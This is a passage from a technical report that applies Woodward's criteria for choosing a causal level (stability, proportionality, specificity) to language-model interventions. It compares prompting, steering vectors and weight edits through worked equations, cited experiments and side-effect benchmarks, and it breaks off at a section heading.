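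## What makes one causal level a better choice than another?

Woodward's test separates causes from non-causes, but it doesn't rank the causes. Tom's father's death, Tom's grief and the brain state that realizes it may all pass, and a doctor who accepts all three as causes still has to decide which one to treat. *Variable Values*, an abstract about choosing causes in medicine, describes the same problem for disease in general. In the cake example, a system prompt, a steering vector and an edit to the weights can each make a model answer "450°F", so each is a cause of the answer, and the test doesn't show which one to change.

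The test is lenient by design, since a cause passes if a single change to it would alter the effect in one unusual setting. As *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally* points out, such a criterion doesn't quantify a causal relation, so it is little help in comparing two. In 2010 Woodward described three respects in which genuine causes differ by degrees: stability, proportionality and specificity. None of them favors high or low levels as such. In *Levels*, the slides of a talk, Woodward calls the choice of level an empirical matter and says it is a mistake to think that a lower level always gives a better explanation.

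### Stability

A causal relation is stable to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) illustrates this with an example that Woodward borrowed from Kendler. Suppose a gene makes people take risks, and Mary, who carries it, went bungee-jumping. The claim that the gene causes bungee-jumping and the claim that it causes risk-taking both pass the test. But the gene leads to bungee-jumping only in people who can afford it and live near a place that offers it, whereas it leads to risk-taking wherever there is a risk to take, such as driving too fast. The link to risk-taking is more stable and seems to explain Mary's behavior better.

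A strong causal link can still be unstable. If everyone with a gene for risk-taking happened to live next to a bungee-jumping site, the gene might raise the rate of bungee-jumping as much as the rate of risk-taking, but its effect on bungee-jumping would still depend on where they lived. Averages can also hide instability, because a drug that helps every patient a little may have the same average effect as one that helps half of them a lot and the rest not at all.

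Blanchard and colleagues distinguish two ways of making a causal claim more stable. The first, breadth, is to find a relation that holds in more circumstances. Pregnancy can cause a blockage in the lungs by causing a blood clot, but smoking can cause clots too, so "clots cause blockages" holds wherever "pregnancy causes blockages" does, and in other cases as well. The second, guidance, is to state a condition that the relation depends on. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" covers no more cases than "high cholesterol causes heart disease", since only the low-density kind causes the disease, but a doctor can use it to decide which kind to measure.

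### Proportionality

A proportional cause includes all the detail that matters to the effect and no more. The standard example is the pigeon from the exclusion debate, which pecked at a scarlet card but would have pecked at any red one. "Scarlet" is too specific, and "colored" is too general because the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a green card.

Under Woodward's 2010 definition, a description of the cause should give accurate information about when the effect would take each of its possible states, and should not distinguish between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect. "Red or not red" meets both conditions because its two states match "pecks" and "doesn't peck" one to one.

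Philosophers disagree about whether a causal claim is false when the cause it cites is out of proportion to the effect. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* describes a 32-pound picture that falls off a wall because its support can't hold more than 20 pounds. On a strict view, it is false that the picture fell because it weighed 32 pounds, and true that it fell because it weighed more than 20. Woodward holds the milder view that such overly detailed claims can be true but explain less.

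### Specificity

"Specificity" has two meanings here. One concerns fine control, which is usually illustrated by comparing a dimmer, which can set a lamp to many levels of brightness, with an on-off switch, which can set it to only two. *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* credits the philosopher Kenneth Waters with the idea that a cause is specific if many different changes in it would produce many different changes in the effect. In a cell, changing the sequence of a stretch of DNA changes the sequence of the RNA copied from it, letter by letter, whereas removing the enzyme that does the copying only stops the copying.

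Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causal specificity*, propose a way to measure this kind of control with information theory. The quantity is the mutual information between the settings of the cause and the states of the effect,

I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C),

where H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect, in bits, and H(E | C) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows how somebody has set the cause. A dimmer with eight equally likely settings, each giving a different brightness, scores 3 bits. A switch that is on half the time scores 1 bit. But if the dimmer's owner only ever uses "off" and "full", equally often, the dimmer also scores 1 bit. Specificity in this sense is therefore not well defined, as Griffiths and colleagues show, until one says how likely each setting is.

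In the other sense, a cause is specific if it affects one thing and little else. Smoking is a nonspecific cause of lung cancer because it also damages the heart and much of the rest of the body. A switch for a single lamp is specific in this sense but gives only coarse control, whereas a dimmer wired to every lamp in a building gives fine control but has many side effects.

### When the standards conflict

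A cause can do well by one standard and badly by another, as two causes of depression show. Childhood sexual abuse raises the risk of depression in people with very different personalities, incomes and later lives, so the relation is fairly stable. But the relation is not at all specific, because abuse also raises the risk of anxiety, heavy drinking and other problems. Another cause might be a man's belief that losing his job proved him worthless. Changing this belief may relieve his depression without changing much else in his mind. But this relation is less stable, because the same belief might do little harm to someone with a close family or a new job in prospect.

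Neither cause is better in general. The therapist can't undo the man's childhood, so will work on the belief. A government trying to reduce mental illness has good reason to try to prevent abuse. This is a less specific intervention because it also prevents the other effects of abuse, but that is an advantage because nearly all of them are bad. The gene example also involves a trade-off, since describing Mary's behavior as risk-taking makes the claim more stable but less informative about what she will do next weekend.

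### Franklin-Hall's variables problem

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that these standards can't pick out the right level even for the pigeon. She points out that a causal claim compares the actual state of the cause with some alternative, which the usual telling of the example leaves out. If the alternative to scarlet is "not scarlet", the claim does badly, because the pigeon also pecks at crimson. But if the alternative is cyan, a greenish blue, the two states of the cause match the two states of the effect perfectly, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan. "Scarlet rather than cyan" then satisfies Woodward's definition just as well as "red rather than not red" does.

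This works for any event. We can compare the exact state of the world that led to it with any other exact state that would have led to something else. The two states match the two outcomes one to one, however much irrelevant detail their descriptions contain.

An obvious repair is to require that the alternatives cover every possibility, but this favors causes that are too broad. It does rank "red or not red" above "scarlet or cyan", which leaves out crimson, green and all the other colors. But suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated part of its brain. "Red card, food, tickling or stimulation, as against none of these" covers more possibilities than "red or not red", so it ranks higher still. By the same reasoning, instead of saying that rabbits became scarce because foxes multiplied, ecologists would have to cite a single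 enormous cause consisting of foxes or floods or hunters or rabbit influenza or earthquakes. Franklin-Hall says such explanations suffer from "explanatory hypoxia", because they are pitched at such a high level that they give little information about what happened.

Requiring a cause to be stable doesn't rule out causes that are too broad to explain much. The red card makes the pigeon peck only in good light, and food may do so only if the air carries its smell to the pigeon. The combined cause, "a red card, or food, or …", depends on all these conditions, so it is less stable than the red card alone. But we can write the conditions into the cause, which becomes "a red card in good light, or food with moving air, or …". This cause matches the effect one to one, covers every possibility and is perfectly stable against background changes, but citing it amounts to saying that the pigeon pecked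 because something happened that makes it peck.

Franklin-Hall traces the problem to what interventionists count as a variable. They accept anything with at least two possible states, so some strange variable always meets the standards. One solution would be to allow only variables that correspond to natural divisions in the world, but she suspects philosophers would just copy these from whatever scientists already use.

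### Woodward's and Blanchard's replies

In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) concedes the point about scarlet and cyan and replaces his definition. The new definition starts from a given effect and compares the available explanations of it. Other things being equal, the better explanation shows more fully how the effect depends on its causes. "Scarlet rather than cyan" is a worse explanation because it leaves out what the pigeon does when shown crimson or green.

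The new definition also drops the requirement of a one-to-one match, in response to an example from the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. If X = 3 and X = 22 both lead to Y = 6, it seems absurd to fault the claim that Y is 6 because X is 3. But without this requirement, a complete list of shades that notes which ones make the pigeon peck does as well as "red or not red". Woodward accepts this and says that proportionality permits the coarser description without requiring it. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* observes that in doing so he gives up trying to show that high-level explanations are better in principle. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, is not convinced that Shapiro and Sober's example should lead anyone to stop preferring "red".

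Woodward justifies the coarser description by a relation he calls conditional irrelevance. The shade of the card matters to whether the pigeon pecks, since some shades are red and others aren't. But as long as the card is red, changing its shade makes no further difference. Similarly, one can predict a gas's pressure at a given volume from its temperature, without tracking the motions of its molecules. Whether such details are irrelevant depends on the system and the chosen effect. If the pigeon pecked harder at scarlet than at crimson, "red" would leave out something relevant to explaining how hard it pecked.

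Woodward replies that the combined cause treats several variables as one. An experimenter can show a red card with or without tickling the pigeon, and a blindfold would block the card's effect but not the tickling's. A model that lists the causes separately can represent these facts and a model with one combined cause can't, so the separate list shows more of what pecking depends on. The same reply seems to work when the conditions are part of the cause, since an experimenter can change the light without changing the card. But Woodward offers no general rule for when to combine variables, so the reply doesn't completely solve the problem.

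Blanchard adds that we explain an event to identify interventions that would have changed it. "Red, fed or tickled" doesn't show which of these to prevent. He limits the complaint to single events. A list of all the ways to make pigeons peck is a good answer to the question of why pigeons peck in general.

A cause can be too general even if its description contains no "or". *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses the claims that Socrates died because he drank hemlock and because he drank some poison. Poison is the more general cause, but it hardly seems the better explanation. Woodward's reply about separate variables doesn't help much here, because hemlock and arsenic can be two values of one variable. It seems more promising to ask why someone wants to know the cause. A doctor looking for an antidote needs the name of the poison, while a policeman deciding whether to open a murder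 inquiry may not.

### Choosing variables for a purpose

Ross argues in *Causal Explanation in Biology* (2026) that an explanation needs a precise target before anyone can say which causes are relevant. Biologists who ask why some fruit flies have brick-red eyes might mean brick-red rather than white, or brick-red rather than scarlet, and different genes may explain the two contrasts. She thinks this doesn't make explanation subjective, because once the researcher has chosen the question, the facts determine which causes give control over the effect. Woodward also accepts that the choice of effect reflects people's interests, and thinks any theory of explanation has to allow for this.

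A more practical view judges the variables themselves by their usefulness. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* adopts Woodward's view that a theory of causal reasoning should help people achieve their goals, and applies it to the question of how fine-grained a variable should be. Campbell had earlier proposed favoring variables that people can currently manipulate. For example, one can change what someone does by talking to him, but not easily by adjusting his neurons. Franklin-Hall objects that the best explanation would then depend on the tools available at the time, and that astronomers explain stars that nobody can manipulate.

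Her objection is persuasive if the aim is to understand why something happened. It matters much less to someone choosing how to change a language model, because that choice also depends on which tools are available. A developer who can't access a model's activations gains little from learning that steering would have been more specific.

### Measuring the standards in a language model

Woodward developed these standards for sciences such as biology and psychiatry. The translation below into measurements on language models is this report's own. As a precedent, *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) uses the work of Griffiths and colleagues to quantify proportionality and specificity.

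All the measurements are based on the size of an intervention's effect. Let Δ(c) be the change the intervention makes to the target behavior in context c, such as the change in the probability that the model answers "450°F".

**Stability** is the share of the effect that remains in new contexts:

R(c) = Δ(c) / Δ(c₀),

where c₀ is the context in which the developer first tested the intervention. New contexts might include a question in French, a request for a whole recipe, or a user who says that 450°F will burn the cake. Suppose that one intervention raises the probability by 80 percentage points at first, by 72 in French and by 8 when the user objects. Another manages 80 at first and 40 in each of the new contexts. Both retain half their effect on average, but the first almost fails when challenged. One should therefore report the spread of R, or its lowest value, along with the average.

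**Specificity** is measurable as side effects per unit of target effect. If Δₖ is the change in some other behavior k, and there are K of these, the ratio is

s = (|Δ₁| + … + |Δ_K|) / (K · |Δ_target|),

and lower is better. The toy layer from the cake example gives a simple case, with the second output for cake as the target and the second output for bread as the only side effect. Steering raised both by 2, so s = 1. The rank-one edit without C raised cake by 2 and bread by 1, so s = 0.5. The AlphaEdit solution left bread alone, so s = 0. In a real model the ratio depends heavily on which other behaviors one tests and on whether their scales are comparable. An intervention can score zero simply because nobody looked in the right place.

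Assessing **proportionality** here means comparing the settings of the intervention with the possible states of the behavior. Suppose a developer wants to be able to make the model recommend 350°F, 400°F or 450°F. A prompt can name any of the three. A steering vector made by contrasting 350°F with 450°F might jump from one to the other as its strength m increases and never produce 400°F, so it would cover only two of the three states. The comparison can also include how many settings produce the same state. A thousand wordings of a prompt may all lead to 450°F, which is harmless under Woodward's newer definition as long as the developer knows that they do. Coverage overlaps with the dimmer's kind of specificity, because a cause that can't produce some states of the effect also gives less control over it.

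Franklin-Hall's examples show how such tests can mislead. Comparing a steering vector at strength 0 with the same vector at strength 2 is like comparing scarlet with cyan, because the two settings may match two answers perfectly without showing what happens at the strengths in between. A variable defined as "any prompt, vector or weight change that makes the model say 450°F" also predicts the answer perfectly, but a developer can't act on it. It is safer to choose the target behavior, the range of settings and the contexts before testing.

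### Why durability is a separate question

A stable relation can have a short-lived effect. An electric current in a wire produces a magnetic field in almost any surroundings, but the field disappears when the current stops. An unstable relation can also have a lasting effect, as when a falling bookshelf breaks someone's bone. This happens only if the person is standing in the wrong place, but putting the shelf back doesn't mend the bone.

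An intervention is stable if its effect holds across contexts while it is in place, and durable if the effect lasts over time. Even if a steering vector changed the model's answer in every context that anyone tried, its effect would end once the developer stopped adding it, apart from any steered answers still in the conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and those changes remain after training, but the new behavior may appear only for questions that resemble the training data. Developers can measure durability by repeating the same test questions later, for example after a long conversation, after further training or after removing the intervention.

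Whether fine-tuning lasts longer than steering depends on what counts as the fine-tuning intervention. If it is the training run, the effect continues after the intervention ends. If it is the presence of the trained addition BA, detaching BA removes the effect, much as switching off a steering vector does.

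## Are prompting, steering and weight changes different interventions at all?

Detaching a LoRA update resembles switching off a steering vector because both changes fit one equation. Xu and colleagues take the layer h' = Wh + b and allow a change to each of its fixed parts:

h' = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb).

The numbers m₁ and m₂ set the strength of each change. Steering changes only b, with the steering vector v as Δb, because adding mv to a layer's output is the same as adding it to b. LoRA changes W, with the product BA as ΔW, and keeps b fixed. Prompting changes h, but one can also rewrite a prompt as a weight change.

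If prompting, steering and weight changes are all the same change written in different ways, it makes little sense to ask which level is best. Whether they are the same depends on how many inputs each equivalence covers, since some equivalences hold for every input and others for only one.

### One equation for steering and weight changes

For a layer with 8,192 numbers going in and 8,192 coming out, the methods compare as follows.

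| Method | ΔW | Δb | What it adds to the output | Numbers to set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | None | v | mv, the same for every input | 8,192 |
| ROME edit | Rank one | None | One direction, scaled by how well the input matches the key | About 16,000 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | BA | None | mBAh | About 1 million |
| Fine-tuning the whole layer | Any | Any | m(ΔWh + Δb) | About 67 million |

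Adding a steering vector is the same as changing the bias b, so every steering vector is a weight change. But most weight changes can't be reduced to a steering vector, because their effect depends on the input. In the toy layer, the AlphaEdit solution moved cake to (1, 3) and left bread at (1, 0), whereas a constant vector would have shifted both by the same amount.

Changing a weight matrix can have the same effect as adding a fixed vector if all the inputs have something in common. In the toy layer, the first entry is 1 for both cake and bread, so adding 2 to the weight that connects the first input to the second output adds (0, 2) to both outputs, as steering did.

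Xu and colleagues also trained a steering vector, a LoRA update and a direct weight change for the same concepts, then varied the strength m of each. The log-odds of the wanted concept and the coherence changed with m in much the same way for all three. The strength of a weight change can thus be adjusted like that of a steering vector, because anyone who has the weight change ΔW can apply half of it or subtract it. But these tests used questions about the target concept, so they don't show that the methods would have similar effects on unrelated questions.

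The equation covers one matrix at a time, but a real layer also has a nonlinear step and a skip connection, which adds the layer's input back to its output. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works out how far the equivalence holds when these are included. The paper uses "steering" more broadly, to mean a trained shift that may depend on the activation it changes.

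Shifting the input h of a feed-forward network by a small Δh adds WΔh to the output of its first matrix, W. Changing that matrix by a small ΔW adds (ΔW)h, so for a given input either change can replace the other. No shift to the network's input can replace a change to its second matrix in this way, so it is better to steer after the network. Adila and colleagues got the best results by steering after the skip connection. Their average accuracy there was within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters.

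Even so, the two methods can't express all the same functions. Take a block that outputs x + F(x), where x is a single number and F(x) equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The block turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 unchanged. Suppose we want it to leave 1 unchanged and turn −1 into −2.

- Fine-tuning the weight on F can't change the output for −1, because F is zero there.
- Steering, in the form of multiplying the whole output by some number, can't do it either, because the output for 1 will always be −2 times the output for −1.
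- Both together succeed. Setting the weight on F to −0.5 and doubling the sum gives 2(1 − 0.5) = 1 and 2(−1) = −2.

The argument treats F as fixed, so fine-tuning the earlier weights that produce F might avoid the limit. Training both kinds of change together beat the better of the two alone by up to 3.8%. The gain required a constraint that kept the two from learning the same thing. Without it, joint training was hardly better than either method alone.

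### Rewriting a prompt as a weight change

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed how to replace a prompt with a change to W, the first matrix of the feed-forward network that follows attention. If we ignore the skip connection for now, attention at a given position in the text passes this network a vector a when there is no prompt and a + δ when there is one. Multiplying by W then gives Wa or W(a + δ), respectively.

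To get the second result without the prompt, we need a change ΔW such that

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ), or ΔWa = Wδ.

Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying the rank-one matrix (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖² by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels the denominator. Everything after W receives the same numbers as it would have with the prompt, so the block's output is the same.

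For example, let W be the identity matrix, which passes vectors through unchanged, with a = (3, 4) and δ = (1, 0). With the prompt, W outputs (4, 4). Since ‖a‖² = 25, the first row of ΔW is (3/25, 4/25) and the second is (0, 0). Without the prompt, W + ΔW also outputs (4, 4), because ΔW adds (9 + 16)/25 = 1 to the first entry of (3, 4) and nothing to the second.

The same change does nothing to a token with a' = (4, −3), because the first row gives (12 − 12)/25 = 0. This holds for any vector at right angles to a. A steering vector of (1, 0) would also have turned (3, 4) into (4, 4), but it turns (4, −3) into (5, −3). For a token at (6, 8), the matrix adds (2, 0), while the steering vector still adds (1, 0).

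The prompt itself might have yet another effect, because attention computes a new δ for every token. It could add (1, 0) to the token at (4, −3), or nothing, or (0, 1). The equivalence holds for each input separately, so a prompt and a weight change that have the same effect on one token may have different effects on the next. Dherin and colleagues conclude that in general no single fixed weight change can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly.

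Their formula is ROME's without C, if we take a as the key and W(a + δ) as the new value. The formula for a prompt doesn't need C, which protects other inputs, because it only has to be right for one token.

The skip connection carries δ around the feed-forward network to the block's output, so the translation must also add δ to the last b in the block. The full translation of a prompt therefore consists of a rank-one matrix, like a factual edit, and a vector, like a steering vector. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer transformer trained to predict linear functions from examples. The outputs with the prompt and with the changed weights agreed to about one millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the proof to every position in the text, to later blocks and to the standard arrangement of layer normalization,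 which rescales activations. Each position still needs its own weight change, and the proof covers the generation of only one token.

### Does this explain why prompts work?

The equivalence is exact, but it holds for any weights, including the random weights a network has before training. A random network can't follow instructions, so the equivalence can't explain why prompts work. The equivalence also doesn't depend on attention. The same algebra applies to any layer that can combine an input with a context, including the layers in recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and are usually worse at in-context learning.

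Dherin and colleagues look for an explanation in how ΔW changes as the prompt gets longer. Each additional token changes it a little, and they write these changes as steps of gradient descent, the procedure used in fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this is partly a matter of notation, because one can write any series of additions that way.

Two further results support the comparison between prompting and changing weights. In a transformer with simplified attention and hand-chosen weights, reading a set of examples has exactly the same effect as one step of gradient descent on them. This shows that a transformer could learn from a prompt in this way, but not that trained ones do. The second result comes from comparing a transformer that read examples in its prompt with a copy fine-tuned on the same examples. Error on new questions fell in a similar way in both, and the weight change implied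 by the prompt pointed in a similar direction to the one made by fine-tuning. In a recurrent network, by contrast, the implied weight changes didn't settle down as the prompt grew. These were all small networks that predicted linear functions, a much simpler setting than a chatbot reading instructions.

### Storing a prompt in the weights

A weight change that works for only one token isn't much use, because you have to run the prompt to find δ. Dherin and colleagues therefore proposed a "thought patch", a single fixed change fitted to many tokens. In a one-layer transformer, a patch fitted to a few questions did poorly on new ones, but the gap narrowed as they increased the number of questions to 100.

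Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, developed this into a method for language models. They run a model on several examples of a task, once with the instruction and once without, and record the difference δᵢ at each token and layer. A patch has two parts. The "thought vector" is the average of all the δᵢ, which is the constant vector that fits them with the least squared error. This is close to the difference-in-means method for steering, and they offer it as a reason why that method works. The "thought matrix" is the weight change that fits best:

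ΔW = (Σᵢ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

This is MEMIT's formula without C₀, the term that gives weight to old knowledge.

Suppose the prompt in the example adds (1, 0) to the token at (3, 4) and (0, 1) to the token at (4, −3). The average of these changes, (0.5, 0.5), is wrong for both tokens. The best matrix, with rows (3/25, 4/25) and (4/25, −3/25), gives the right change for both. But a third token at (7, 1) is the sum of the first two, so the matrix must add (1, 1) to it, even if the prompt would have added something else. Once the fitted tokens span the space, linearity fixes the change the matrix makes to every other token.

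Mazzawi and colleagues tested their patches on Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. Its feed-forward networks have no output bias b, so the researchers built the vector's effect into a matrix, much as in the toy layer where both inputs began with 1. They compared the original model, given the instruction, with the patched model, given only the question.

| Task | Original model with instruction | Patched model without it |
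|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate a Spanish word into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up a value in a new 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

The translation scores measure similarity in meaning, and the others measure exact answers. For arithmetic, ten examples were enough to reach 100% accuracy on new problems at the best of ten update steps. For rewriting rude sentences politely, a patch reduced the share of toxic sentences from 90.5% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the instruction, though the rewritten sentences were somewhat less close in meaning to the reference versions.

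The result for capitals is harder to explain. The model already knows many capitals, so the patch only has to store the request to name one. It did so from five examples, and the paper doesn't test whether more examples would have closed the gap.

The dictionary task gives clearer evidence about generalization because Mazzawi and colleagues tested the patch on new wordings. They fitted it on questions such as what an entry's value "is" or "equals", then asked the model to "retrieve" the entry or say what was "stored" there. Accuracy stayed at 100% with one or two entries in the dictionary, but fell to 83.3% with four and from 91% to 42.7% with 32. New wording produces new vectors aᵢ, and the fit to the old vectors determines what the patch does to them. A prompt stays in the text, so attention can compute a new δ for each wording.

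### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow and colleagues compare prompting and steering by their effects on the model's answers, without trying to turn one into the other. Their account uses Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. In logarithms, the rule is a sum:

log odds after the evidence = log odds before it + strength of the evidence.

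The log odds before the evidence are the prior log odds. On this account, examples in the prompt act as evidence that the model should answer as someone with a certain trait would. Steering changes the prior. If N is the number of examples and m the steering strength, the log odds that the model's answer fits the trait are

β₀ + κm + γN^(1−α).

Here β₀ is the starting point, κ and γ measure how strongly steering and examples affect the sum, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before. As the sum increases, the model's probability of giving the answer rises in an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly around 50%, and then slowly again.

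To test for an interest in music, for example, the researchers show the model a statement that a music lover might make and ask whether it is something the model would say. With invented values of β₀ = 1, κ = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds without any intervention are 1, and the model gives the music lover's answer 73% of the time. Steering away from the trait with m = −1.5 subtracts 3, which lowers the log odds to −2, or 12%. If, with the same steering, the prompt also contains four earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered like a music lover, they add √4 = 2, which raises the log odds to 0, or 50%. Sixteen such exchanges would instead add 4, which raises the log odds to 2, or 88%.

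The formula also predicts how many examples it takes to reach 50% at a given steering strength. With these numbers, it takes one example at m = −1, four at m = −1.5 and nine at m = −2. A small change in steering can therefore have a large effect when the prompt has already brought the model close to the threshold, and almost none when the model is far from it.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B and predicted its answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. Across five personas the model rarely adopts by itself, the average correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. It was also 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B, whose answers changed after fewer examples. For traits the model shows readily, such as an interest in music or science, the correlation was 0.87.

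These fits are close for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but they use averages over many prompts and don't show that the model carries out Bayesian inference internally. The labels are also partly a matter of choice. Because the terms add up, the formula would fit the data equally well if we called steering another piece of evidence. Steering is called a prior because its effect in log odds is the same whatever the prompt contains.

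The formula holds only over a limited range of m. With very strong steering in either direction, the model's answers drift toward 50%, even after many examples. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues also computed steering vectors from text that already contained examples. These vectors pointed in a noticeably different direction from those computed without examples and had a weaker effect when scaled to the same length. This would be surprising if examples simply moved the activations further along the original steering vector, and the researchers say it needs more research.

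### What a prompt does at each token

The music questions have one-word answers, so a single number can summarize an intervention's effect. In a longer answer, a prompt can act at many tokens, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured its effect at each one. They had a model write a response under an instruction, then ran the model on the same response without the instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference at each token is, in effect, the steering vector that the prompt applied there.

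In one example, Llama 3.2 3B is instructed to flatter a user who complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial. The instruction changed the activations strongly at punctuation between sentences and at points where the response could turn toward or away from flattery, but hardly at all at some other tokens. A likely reason is that in the middle of a phrase, the next word is often the same with or without the instruction. Other traits and models showed similar patterns.

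A prompt would be equivalent to a constant steering vector if it pushed the activations in the same direction at every token and by the same amount. Heyman and Vandeputte keep the assumption about direction and drop the one about amount. Their replacement for a prompt, which they call a PSR (Prompt Steering Replacement) model, computes the amount from the activation itself:

h' = h + α · max(0, w·h + c) · z.

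The vector z is the direction, α is the overall strength, and w and c are learned. If w·h + c is negative, nothing happens. If it is positive, the formula is a case of Xu and colleagues' equation, with αzwᵀ as a rank-one change to the weights and αcz as a change to b. A PSR model thus combines a steering vector, something like a small weight edit, and a switch that turns both off where they aren't needed.

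Heyman and Vandeputte trained these models on responses in which the prompt had worked, and measured how closely the resulting activations matched those under the prompt. A perfect match scores 0, and leaving the model alone scores 1. Constant steering at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer, so it moved the activations further from their prompted values. In later layers the score fell below 1, which suggests that these layers partly correct the mismatch. A PSR model that acted at every layer came much closer to the prompted activations. From layer 10 onward, it matched them better than other prompts asking for the same trait did.

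For several instructions about the format of an answer, training the PSR model to match the prompted activations hardly reduced the mismatch, probably because the effect of these prompts doesn't lie along a single direction. In such cases it worked better to train the PSR model to make the prompted response likely, without requiring the activations to match. The model could then often follow the instruction, but its activations differed from those the prompt produced.

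Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask whether steering can ever match a prompt exactly. They consider a single attention head and a prompt of one added token. Attention takes a weighted average, so steering must give the original token the combined weight and average value of both tokens. Suppose the original token has weight 1 and value 0, and the added token has weight 3 and value 4. Together they have weight 4 and an average value of 3, so steering the original token to weight 4 and value 3 gives the same head output as the prompt. This is possible if some direction changes how much attention the token gets without changing its value.

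But the attention weights depend on which position is attending. For another position, the weights might be 3 and 1, which would make the average value 1. The same steering vector works exactly for a certain family of positions, and elsewhere the error is at most proportional to the distance from that family. When Zhu and Zhu tested this on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the error grew with distance and was generally larger for longer prompts. They don't claim that the match would hold while a model freely generates text.

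In a second set of experiments, steering was applied only at the last token of the prompt. This often kept much of the effect of steering at every token, even on the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. The influence may pass through the altered activations, which later tokens can still attend to, through the words the model has written, or both. If it passes through the words, steering has become a kind of prompting. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

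### What the equivalences show about levels

Steering and a change to the bias b are completely equivalent because both add the same vector to the same layer for every input. No test of the model's answers could tell them apart while they are in place. They differ only in where the vector is stored and when it is added. Anyone who argues that steering is shallow and weight changes are deep therefore needs a reason other than location, such as that a change to the weight matrix W can express more functions.

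The equivalence between a prompt and a weight change is much weaker, because the weight change is different for each token and calculating it requires running the prompt. This matters because, on Woodward's account, a causal claim is about what would happen under various changes, so two interventions that give (4, 4) for one token may still be different causes. We would have to know what each does to (4, −3), (6, 8) and the other tokens the model is likely to process. Comparing them on (3, 4) alone is not enough, just as comparing only scarlet with cyan is not enough in the pigeon example.

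So finding a weight change that reproduces a behavior doesn't show that the behavior came from the weights. The formula gives such a change for almost any output that a prompt produces, even though the prompt leaves the actual weights unchanged.

How similar two interventions are also depends on how finely we describe their effects. If we only care how often the model answers like a music lover, examples and steering are nearly interchangeable over the range where Bigelow and colleagues' formula holds. Once we know the log odds of such an answer, it makes little further difference whether examples or steering produced them. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance, and it justifies describing both interventions as changes to one high-level variable. If we care about a whole page of text, that variable leaves out where in the text each intervention acts, which Heyman and Vandeputte found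 to be very different for a prompt and a constant vector.

A developer can test whether two interventions are equivalent for some purpose by adjusting their strengths until they have the same effect on one set of questions, then comparing them on questions not used in the adjustment. On the original questions alone, the dictionary patch would have seemed equivalent to a prompt, with 91% against 100%, but the two differed on the reworded questions.

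## Which interventions reach their target with the fewest side effects?

Two interventions that change a behavior by the same amount can have very different harmful side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), the broadest comparison so far, compares 23 methods using a set of tests called SteerScope. In these tests, no steering method produced more of the wanted behavior than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects.

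### How SteerScope measures side effects

Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, which have about two and nine billion weights. Nineteen of the methods change activations. The other four are two kinds of prompt, LoRA, and fine-tuning of all weights. The targets were 500 concepts, each with a short description. A method succeeds if the model works the target concept into its answer to an ordinary request. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

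For the main prompt, another model wrote a short instruction for each concept. The second prompt was one fixed sentence telling the model to bring in the concept even if the answer made no sense. Most of the other methods learned from 72 pairs of answers per concept, with each pair containing one answer that included the concept and one that didn't.

Eleven of SteerScope's 15 measures track side effects: relevance to the request, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. The other four are concept expression, how much of the effect remains in other languages, and two measures of how much a method depends on its training data.

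To combine the eleven, Yang and colleagues express each change as a share of the measure's scale:

dⱼ = (score without the intervention − score with it) / length of the scale.

They reverse the sign for measures such as bias, where a lower score is better. The composite side effect is the plain average,

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11.

Suppose fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, accuracy on knowledge questions falls from 60% to 55%, and nothing else changes. Then D = (0.2 + 0.05)/11, or about 0.02. A serious loss in one ability can have little effect on this average, and an improvement on one measure can cancel a loss on another.

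### Prompting against steering

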